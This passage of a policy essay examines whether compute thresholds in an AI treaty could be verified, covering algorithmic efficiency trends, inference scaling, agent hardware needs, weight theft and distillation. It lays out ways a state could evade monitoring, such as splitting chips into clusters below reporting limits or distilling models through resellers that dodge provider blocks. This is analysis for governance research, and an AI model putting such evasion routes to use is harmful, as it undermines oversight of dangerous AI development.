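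The alternatives also rely on little data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) also tried the direct method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they put the result in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. Scher replied that their preferred method depends on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on both of that group's studies, reviewed the published estimates and found error bars that ranged from 1.1× to 300× a year. His own guess is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, though he says it might change from day to day. The estimates are uncertain partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and the statistical models make doubtful assumptions. For example, Ho's 2024 study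 assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic has argued that correcting this could make progress look several times slower.

Experiments avoid some of these problems, but so far only at a very small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of the public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Efficiency improved by 1.57× a year. Over the whole period, better data alone improved it by 12×, and better recipes alone by 3.7×. Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure is lower than others. They used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, and some methods help only in larger runs. They also left out synthetic data and data written by human experts.

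The rate of catching up is usually the one that matters for a treaty, because a violator would mostly be reproducing what others had already done. But Scher's figures include the benefit of learning from existing models. If a threshold had kept everyone from reaching a new capability, the first violator would have no stronger model to learn from and would probably need more compute than his trend implies.

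### What the rates mean for inspectors

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take only 3×10^24 FLOP after about 3.2 years if training efficiency improves 3× a year, 1.5 years at 10×, or 0.9 years at 50×. To finish the training in 90 days at 40% utilization, a developer would need about 32,000 H100-equivalents today but only about 1,000 after that decline. Satellites would easily reveal the larger site but would probably miss the smaller one.

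The same calculation shows when sites of different sizes would be able to train such a model in 90 days. Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the draft treaty on superintelligence sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s.

| Yearly gain | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3×** | 1.1 years | 3.2 years | 6.9 years |
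| **10×** | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| **50×** | 0.3 years | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a search for large buildings would cover the capability for only about a year. A register that accounted for every cluster above 16 H100s would cover it for two to seven years. A violator who trained for longer than 90 days would shorten these times.

One well-known model already needed surprisingly little hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that, despite American export controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 in 2.788 million hours of chip time. That equals about 1,300 chips running for 90 days. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export. The total covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it, but a secret project could copy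 methods that others had already tested.

### Whether small developers gain as much

The formula assumes that everyone gets the same yearly gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. The improvements they tested reduced compute by a factor of less than 10, and others they knew only from the literature might add another factor of less than 10. The combined saving would be less than 100×, far below the 22,000× that Epoch AI's 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

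To explain the gap, the researchers trained models of several sizes. Before 2017 the leading language models used a design called the LSTM, which the transformer has since replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, gives an advantage of roughly 350×. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which also matters more in large runs, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360× gain the researchers could reconstruct. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed separating methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large runs.

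If most gains from better methods depend on scale, a group with little compute gets few of them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over the whole period, which is less than hardware improved. Limits on compute might also slow further progress, and so the decay of the thresholds, because researchers could neither use nor easily discover methods that work only in very large runs. This may be the best reason to think thresholds could last longer than the table suggests.

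The evidence comes from tiny models, though, with at most 29 million parameters. Ho describes extending the results to full-size models as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at 6,930×, about twice the current figure, so the result is sensitive to the details. The experiments did not test the effect of better data, and the study stops at 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

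A hidden site would also be large by the study's standard. In 90 days, 16 H100s can perform about 5×10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the study's 2023 scale, and 1,000 H100s can perform more than 200 times the 2023 scale. A government with a thousand hidden chips would therefore get the full benefit of the transformer. The study's finding is more reassuring about hobbyists and small criminal groups.

Other evidence suggests that small projects have gained a lot. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. The compute needed to reach a fixed, low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when the analysis included small developers. Those figures combine progress shared across the field with the skill of particular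 companies and the peculiarities of individual models. The shared progress alone was only 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which would partly offset the advantage of scale.

### What the largest developers gain

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. Through the access effect, more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, partly because hardware became cheaper. Through the performance effect, everyone gets a better model for the same money. The developers with the most compute benefit from the same discoveries, so they usually stay ahead and reach new capabilities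 first.

This gives governments some warning, because a dangerous capability would probably appear first at one of the few very large sites that inspectors can find easily. If it first appeared in a training run matching the largest known one, about 5×10^26 FLOP, the formula implies that a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reproduce it about 4.7 years later if training efficiency improves 3× a year, 2.2 years later at 10× and 1.3 years later at 50×. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use this time to build defenses, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

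MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy, argues that each additional dollar of training compute buys less improvement, so cheaply trained "meek" models will approach the best ones. Mertens and colleagues found no sign of this at the frontier, where differences in compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. But the best models' lead gives little protection against some dangers. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, a better model elsewhere may not stop them, and Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favor the attacker.

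A cap on compute also changes who benefits from the performance effect. It would stop leading developers from using more compute, but they could still use it more efficiently. If efficiency improved 10× a year, a developer who stayed at a limit of 10^25 FLOP could, after one year, legally train a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began. A fixed cap therefore slows progress in the most capable models without stopping it, and parties that want a freeze would have to keep lowering the cap.

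### Lowering the threshold

If training efficiency improves 10× a year, a limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^25 after one year and 10^24 after two. The starting limit is about the lowest that inspectors could enforce with satellites alone, so after the first revision they would depend on chip tracking and inspections. Each revision would also give them far more places to check, including universities, hospitals and small companies that have no interest in building a frontier model. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

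The parties would also have to agree on how far to lower the limit. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. Even within one company, the efficiency of two models could differ by a factor of more than 40. A limit based on the average developer would miss the most efficient ones, while a limit based on the most efficient would restrict many harmless projects. Negotiators might disagree by a factor of ten about what the evidence showed, and a state that wanted to continue training could use that uncertainty to delay every revision.

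A treaty could instead lower the limit automatically by a fixed factor each year. The parties would not have to renegotiate the limit, but they would have to guess the rate. They would leave dangerous models legal if they guessed too low, and shut down harmless work sooner than necessary if they guessed too high. Given Ho's range of 2× to 50×, a fixed schedule would probably need regular correction anyway.

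### Why methods are hard to contain

States could try to slow the decay of compute thresholds by restricting research into cheaper training. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary for a pause lasting more than a few months. Inspectors would then have to control information, which is also the main difficulty in limiting cyber weapons. One researcher may be able to explain a cheaper training method to another in an afternoon, and no register would show that it had spread.

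Methods have spread in much the same ways as exploits. Pilz and colleagues say they spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. Developers have slowed this spread by becoming more secretive. For example, OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Mertens and colleagues infer from the large differences between companies that methods spread more slowly than many people assume. Secrecy also makes a threshold harder to set, because inspectors cannot know how little compute the best methods require.

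A training method is in one respect harder to contain than an exploit, because no software patch can make it useless. Barnett accordingly rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. But using a stolen training method still requires the chips, whereas a stolen exploit may need only a laptop. As long as a dangerous model takes thousands of chips to train, inspectors can look for the hardware even after the method is widely known.

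Inspectors could also gather some evidence about the research. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can advance frontier research, so a government that recruited many of them into a secret program might attract notice. But a state could refuse to open its classified laboratories, and researchers could move to a country outside the agreement. Interviews would also become less useful as AI systems took over more of the research, since a government could then improve its methods without recruiting anyone.

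## Capability gained when a model is run

A cap on training doesn't restrict what happens afterward. The owner of a trained model can get better results by using more compute each time it runs, without changing the weights.

A model can solve harder problems if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which lets it split a problem into steps and catch its own mistakes. With tools, it can run code, search the web and act on the results. Developers call a model that works this way over many steps an agent, and they can run thousands of agents at once. They can also have a model try the same problem repeatedly and keep the best attempt.

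The chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts, as it does with inspectors' random checks. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. Repetition helps only if the model has some chance of finding the right answer and someone can recognize it.

### Measured gains

Some of the clearest measurements come from hacking exercises run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

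AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the gain by how long the tasks take people. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need: thousands for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only on hacking and software engineering.

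The gains are smaller in some other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow, along with unlimited chances to submit an answer:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath** (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
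| **Humanity's Last Exam** (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| **TerminalBench** (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| **HealthBench** (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains in the two computing tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already large, since AISI found an improvement of about 25% on the same tests when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed even when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

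On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 points when it did not. Hackers usually get such feedback automatically, since an exploit either works or fails.

More compute does not help forever. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, let four commercial agent systems spend up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems such as speeding up code. They rated the results with Elo scores, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into a scale of strength. For comparison, they worked out what an owner would gain by simply restarting from scratch and keeping the best result:

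Elo gain = 400 × log10(*n* ÷ *m*)

Here the owner makes *n* attempts instead of *m*. The formula follows from a simple fact: if all the attempts are equally good on average, the best one is *n*/*m* times as likely to come from the larger group. Ten times as many attempts therefore add 400 points. (This shows how often the larger group wins, but not by how much.)

The agents kept improving up to the 100-million-token limit. At first they often gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, but at the largest budgets all four gained less than that. On one puzzle, splitting the budget among three separate sessions beat both a single long session and ten short ones. A developer with a lot of compute can therefore keep improving results by running agents in parallel after a single agent's gains slow, as long as each has enough tokens to make progress.

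### How far inference can replace training

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, was an early warning that this could undermine training thresholds. Ord proposes a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

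The draft treaty on superintelligence caps training at 10^24 FLOP. If the owner of a model trained at that cap used 10,000 times the normal amount of inference, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model might perform almost like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Ord acknowledges that many methods stop improving long before that point, although developers were raising the limit quickly. A later version, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says more cautiously that heavy inference could "potentially undermine" rules based on training compute.

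In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the worry against public benchmark results and concluded that inference weakens the treaty's thresholds but does not break them. In every period studied, scores leveled off beyond some number of tokens, and models trained with more compute did better at any inference budget. The project was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposed the treaty, and one of the treaty's drafters mentored it.

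Ruiloba Portilla estimates, close to Ord's figure, that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as many tokens. The example behind this estimate suggests that an evader could need even less. To score 70% on a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, which is only 14 times as many. Each token also takes less compute on the smaller model. The main disagreement with Ord is over how far inference can replace training. Cutting training compute by one factor of 10 looks feasible, but doing so three times in a row looks unlikely.

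The reassuring part rests on data from single runs of each benchmark, which leave out repeated attempts. This gap is important because a group with many agents would use them, and Liu and colleagues found that repeated attempts keep producing gains after a single session slows down. Ruiloba Portilla lists this as a subject for further study. The data are also too sparse to show whether the exchange rate is changing.

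Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap* (2026), calls it "threshold decoupling" when a developer trains a model below a legal threshold and compensates by using more computation when the model is run. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Efficient training may explain part of that result, so the example does not show how much the longer reasoning contributed. R1 would have been illegal under the draft treaty but falls well below the threshold in European law.

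The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares these two rules with Britain's emerging code of practice and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference. A company could increase the compute used for each answer a thousandfold without crossing a legal threshold.

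### Inference used to train the next model

Developers can also use inference to produce training data. They let a model reason at length about many problems, keep the best answers, and train a new model to give those answers without the long reasoning. The new model can then reason at length to produce better data.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. The developers trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, then repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. With search it reached 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

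Nobody knows whether this would work as well for language models, which often lack a clear signal of who won. If it did, inference would speed up training instead of replacing it. The compute would go into improving the model's weights, and the improved model would need less inference. Outsiders would also know less, because a company could improve its models internally for months before releasing one. Ord notes that the EU threshold requires oversight only once a company deploys the model.

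Ruiloba Portilla finds the use of inference to generate training data harder to dismiss than heavy inference at deployment. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year, though estimates vary enormously. Cheap inference makes cheap training data possible, but public data cannot show whether companies are using it to train their next models.

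Generating such data would not take much hardware. A model with 50 billion active parameters performs about 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, so a trillion tokens take about 10^23 FLOP. At 10% utilization, 1,000 H100-equivalents could write them in 12 days. A treaty that allowed inference at monitored sites but banned training there could let a state produce the data openly and train on it elsewhere. Negotiators would have to decide whether compute used to generate data counts toward the cap.

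### Gains from software and private data

Some improvements need hardly any extra compute. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the gains that do not come from the base model into three kinds:

| Gain | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Inference gain** | More compute while the model runs | DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens |
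| **Systems gain** | Tools, instructions and software that coordinates agents | Google's Big Sleep combined a model with a code browser and debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw |
| **Asset gain** | Data, expertise or equipment that the developer lacks | A government could give a model its secret list of software flaws |

They expect further gains as developers put models into robots, let them learn continuously, and deploy so many that their interactions matter.

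Only the gain from inference can be detected through chips and electricity use. The software that turns a model into a skilled hacking agent is ordinary code, and once someone knows how to write it, it spreads as easily as an exploit. A secret list of security flaws is already part of a cyber arsenal. Inspectors could therefore count every chip correctly and still misjudge what those chips could achieve.

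Goemans and colleagues concede that the base model may remain the main constraint, since most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. If it does, a training cap would keep much of its value. But they argue that more people will be able to do dangerous things as cheaper models improve, even if the best models stay ahead.

### How many chips a team of agents needs

Inference runs on chips too, so inspectors might be able to limit it in the same way as training. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter by Anthony Aguirre, argues that the most capable systems need huge amounts of compute both to train and to run, and that authorities can count and audit it in either case. Whether that helps depends on how many chips a dangerous use of a model would need:

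H100-equivalents = agents × tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ (10^15 × utilization)

Suppose 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, using a model with 50 billion active parameters. Each token takes about 10^11 operations, so together the agents need 10,000 × 50 × 10^11, or 5×10^16, operations a second. Chips usually achieve much less of their peak speed when generating text than in training, because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. At 10% utilization, the agents would need 500 H100-equivalents.

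All of these inputs are assumptions. The table changes one at a time and assumes that each H100-equivalent draws a kilowatt:

| Change | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 500 | 0.5 MW |
| **100 agents** | 5 | 5 kW |
| **1 million agents** | 50,000 | 50 MW |
| **5 billion active parameters** | 50 | 50 kW |
| **500 billion active parameters** | 5,000 | 5 MW |
| **5% utilization** | 1,000 | 1 MW |
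| **40% utilization** | 125 | 0.1 MW |
| **Each agent also reads 10 new tokens for each one it writes** | 1,750 | 1.8 MW |

The last row assumes 40% utilization for reading, since chips can process many input tokens at once. Very long documents would add computation, and agents that spent time waiting for their tools would need less.

Only the case with a million agents exceeds about 10 MW, the power level at which satellites reliably reveal a data center. A country that wanted AI workers throughout its economy or armed forces would need large sites that outsiders could easily find, but a team of 10,000 agents would fit in a site that looks like part of a hospital or an office.

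Ten thousand agents would together write about 43 billion tokens a day. If a week of human work takes 1 to 5 billion tokens, as AISI's rough figures suggest, that is the output of perhaps 50 to 200 skilled people, far fewer than ten thousand. The real number could be several times higher, because AISI's totals include the text that agents read as well as what they write. A couple of hundred experts would still be a large team for planning cyberattacks or designing a weapon.

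Inference is also easier to divide among sites than training, because agents working on separate tasks need to exchange only short messages. The 500 H100-equivalents in the base case would fit into 32 clusters of 16, each small enough to escape monitoring under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Even one cluster could run about 320 agents.

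The chip register remains the best evidence, but it would have to be almost perfect, because the base case needs only about one in 40,000 of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might be unaccounted for, which on the same assumptions could run 20 million agents.

The draft treaty relies mainly on acting early. It tries to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model but allows people to keep using existing ones. Its drafters say that if a model could already cause catastrophic harm when run, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures.

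### Proposals for limiting inference

Existing proposals would each give an outsider different evidence:

| Proposal | What an outsider could check | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap on processing speed** | Number and type of chips at known sites | Any group of agents below the cap |
| **Metered licenses** | How much computation each chip has permission to do | Chips without the feature, or whose owner has disabled it |
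| **Declared inference budgets** | The provider's published settings and usage logs | Large numbers of small requests, and models run privately |
| **Monitoring by cloud companies** | Customers' identities and sudden jumps in use | A government's own data centers |

Caps on processing speed are the closest equivalent to a training threshold. Aguirre's ban would start at a peak capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 2 million agents in the base case. The reporting rule would start at 1,000 H100-equivalents, which is too high to cover the team of 10,000 agents. The stricter proposal by Miotti and colleagues would cover that team by requiring a license above 100 H100-equivalents. But inspectors would have to find sites that satellites cannot detect.

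Aguirre also proposes chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their license to compute. Each license could cover a set number of operations, so inspectors could enforce it without reading the user's data. Rivals would have to trust whoever made the chips and issued the licenses, and a government that had the chips might be able to remove the restriction.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the most reasoning a customer can request in a single call to the model. Auditors could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs, and safety testers could test the model at that limit. This would help with commercial services but is poorly suited to a treaty, because the declaration covers only the size of each call, while one agent may make hundreds of calls and an owner may run thousands of agents.

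Cloud companies could look for customers whose inference suddenly increases and check who they are. Only two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review include identity checks on such customers. Goemans and colleagues see serious legal and privacy obstacles, and doubt that harmful use would always be large enough to stand out.

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but Ansari rated none of them adequate against a state that controls its own deployment. One person assigned the ratings, although a second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

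The amount of compute used for inference is a poor guide to its danger, which is a problem for all these proposals but largely not for training caps. A model planning an attack may run on a few hundred chips, while a hundred thousand may be used to answer homework questions. Methods that tell training from inference would not help here, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even those two may become harder to tell apart as the workloads grow more alike. To know what the model was doing, inspectors would need to look at its inputs and outputs or have a trusted program do so. Limits on inference would therefore have the same low distinguishability that makes cyber limits so hard to verify.

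### Comparison with cyber operations

A conventional cyber operation needs skilled people and ordinary computers. Replacing some of the people with AI adds only a small physical requirement. Under the base-case assumptions, 100 agents would need five H100-equivalents, which is less than one ordinary AI server.

An attacker who rents access to a model is easier to catch than one who runs their own copy. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Anthropic controlled the model, so it could detect the misuse and disrupt the campaign. A state that ran a model on its own chips would leave no record of its activity with an outside company.

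Limits on chips would still reduce the number of attacks a state could carry out at once, because twice as many agents can work on twice as many targets. They would do less to hinder a state that concentrated its compute on one important target. AISI found that success rises with the logarithm of the token budget, so if an attacker had a tenth of the compute, its success rate on each task would fall by a fixed number of percentage points rather than by nine-tenths.

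## Trained models that copy like code

Inspectors can look for the chips, power supply and cooling plant while a developer trains a large model, but the finished product is a file. The largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, would keep 100,000 H100-equivalents busy for nearly five months at 40% utilization, while copying the finished weights would take a few hours.

### The file and the machine that runs it

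The size of the file depends on how many parameters the model has (the individual numbers in its weights) and how precisely the owner stores each one. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A connection that carries a billion bits a second can send that file in a little over two hours. Owners can halve its size by rounding each number to half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality.

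To run the model at a useful speed, the owner loads the whole file into the fast memory of AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. The table shows the fewest H100s that could hold a model with a trillion parameters, and the fewest for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that has 2.8 trillion according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*:

| Model | File size | Time to send at 1 gigabit a second | H100s needed to hold it |
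|---|---|---|---|
| **1 trillion parameters, one byte each** | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| **1 trillion parameters, half a byte each** | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 7 |
| **Kimi K3, one byte each** | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours | 35 |
| **Kimi K3, half a byte each** | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 18 |

The chips also need memory for the text they are processing, so the owner of the one-terabyte model would probably use 16 H100s. These draw about 16 kilowatts and are just within the limit above which the draft treaty on superintelligence requires monitoring.

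An owner who can wait may not need AI chips. An ordinary server with enough main memory can hold the file, although it reads the weights much more slowly. If the model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and the memory supplies 400 gigabytes a second, the server can generate at most 8 tokens a second. AISI's rough figures equate an hour of skilled human work to millions of tokens, which would take this server days. That is too slow for most purposes, but no chip register would include the server.

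### Open release

The simplest way for a model to spread is for its developer to publish the weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days these open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models can complete.

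These estimates may understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot look up. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Six months is therefore probably a better estimate of the lag in general ability than three.

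The lag has stayed roughly constant, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Whether it continues to do so depends partly on which companies choose to publish model weights, and Meta and Alibaba have both wavered. Governments could also ban publication. Mozilla notes that Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

Such a ban would be unusually easy to verify, because inspectors can download anything the public can. It would do nothing about the copies people already have.

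### Theft

A thief gets the same file without the owner's permission. In April 2026 Mahmood told a congressional committee that China takes American AI through old-fashioned theft and espionage as well as newer methods. But there is little public evidence that anyone has stolen a leading model's weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, though "trade secrets" could mean chip designs or software as well as weights.

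The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. As with a stolen exploit, the owner may never notice the theft, and a company that did notice might keep quiet.

Theft would also undermine a treaty that checks only training. A state could obey every limit on its own data centers and still possess a model far above the cap by stealing one that someone else had trained. Inspectors would correctly find no violations at any of the state's sites.

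### Distillation

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its file. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains another model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one early project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be reused many times.

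This takes little hardware if the developer starts from a model that already exists. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a student with 32 billion parameters would need:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8×10^20 FLOP

Sixteen H100s could finish that in about a day and a half. The total compute is less than a tenth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold and less than a hundredth of its cap on post-training.

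A student model is less capable than its teacher, and the gap grows as the student gets smaller. On a test of hard science questions, the teacher R1 scored 71.5%, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company approach the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The savings can be much larger if the company wants only one narrow skill, which is worse for a treaty aimed at a particular danger.

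In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this systematically: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly bought access through gray-market resellers called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

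Chinese officials had already responded to the general charge in July, at talks in Chengdu that Reuters later described. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting when it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had called similar White House claims in April "pure slander". Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competing models.

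The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

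The public record favors the more modest account. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16, according to Tunguz. Five weeks is long enough to improve a model with new examples but probably too short to pretrain one with 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot likely used the Fable 5 data only in the last stage of K3's training.

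The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 for R1 and V3, which is puzzling because OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. They may have meant later updates to R1 and V3. None of this shows that the campaigns did not happen, and the agencies presumably have unpublished evidence.

Distillation can transfer a skill from a civilian product to a military one. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, found papers and patents in which Chinese military researchers trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The company that sells access to the teacher model, not an inspector, holds most of the evidence that could expose such a project while it is under way.

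Distillation does need a teacher, though. If a treaty kept everyone from training a model above the cap, nobody could distill one.

### Why the warning has to come during training

Once a banned model exists, a treaty has few remedies. Inspectors can delete a copy they find, but they can't show that it was the only one, whereas removing hidden uranium deprives the state of that material. The parties could still punish the violator or keep the model off monitored chips.

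Monitoring therefore has to raise the alarm early enough for someone to stop the run. The latest useful day for an alarm is:

latest day = (cap ÷ FLOP per day) − days needed to confirm the alarm and stop the run

At 40% utilization, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents performs about 3.5×10^23 FLOP a day and would reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP on day 29. If diplomats and inspectors needed ten days to agree that an alarm was real and shut the site down, they would have to receive the alarm by day 19. A site ten times as large would reach the cap on its third day, before they could shut it down even if they received the alarm in the first minute.

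The sites that are easiest to find therefore leave the least time to respond. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would take more than nine months to reach the cap, but satellites would probably miss it. At the largest sites, a treaty would need continuous monitoring and a standing right to interrupt a suspicious run before investigating it. Operators would resist this because a false alarm could idle billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

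Negotiators could gain time by setting the cap well below the level they fear. If a model became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need another 26 days to reach that level after crossing a cap of 10^25. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, so those copies remain even if a run is stopped late. A model that has completed 90% of its training may be nearly as useful as the finished one, and anyone with more chips can continue from the saved copy.

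Cyber inspectors would have no comparable period of warning, since the first sign of an exploit may be the attack.

### AI models that can hack

A model that finds and exploits software flaws is both an AI system and a cyber tool. Its training may be as visible as any other large training run, but once its weights have been released or stolen, the model is harder to control than most malware.

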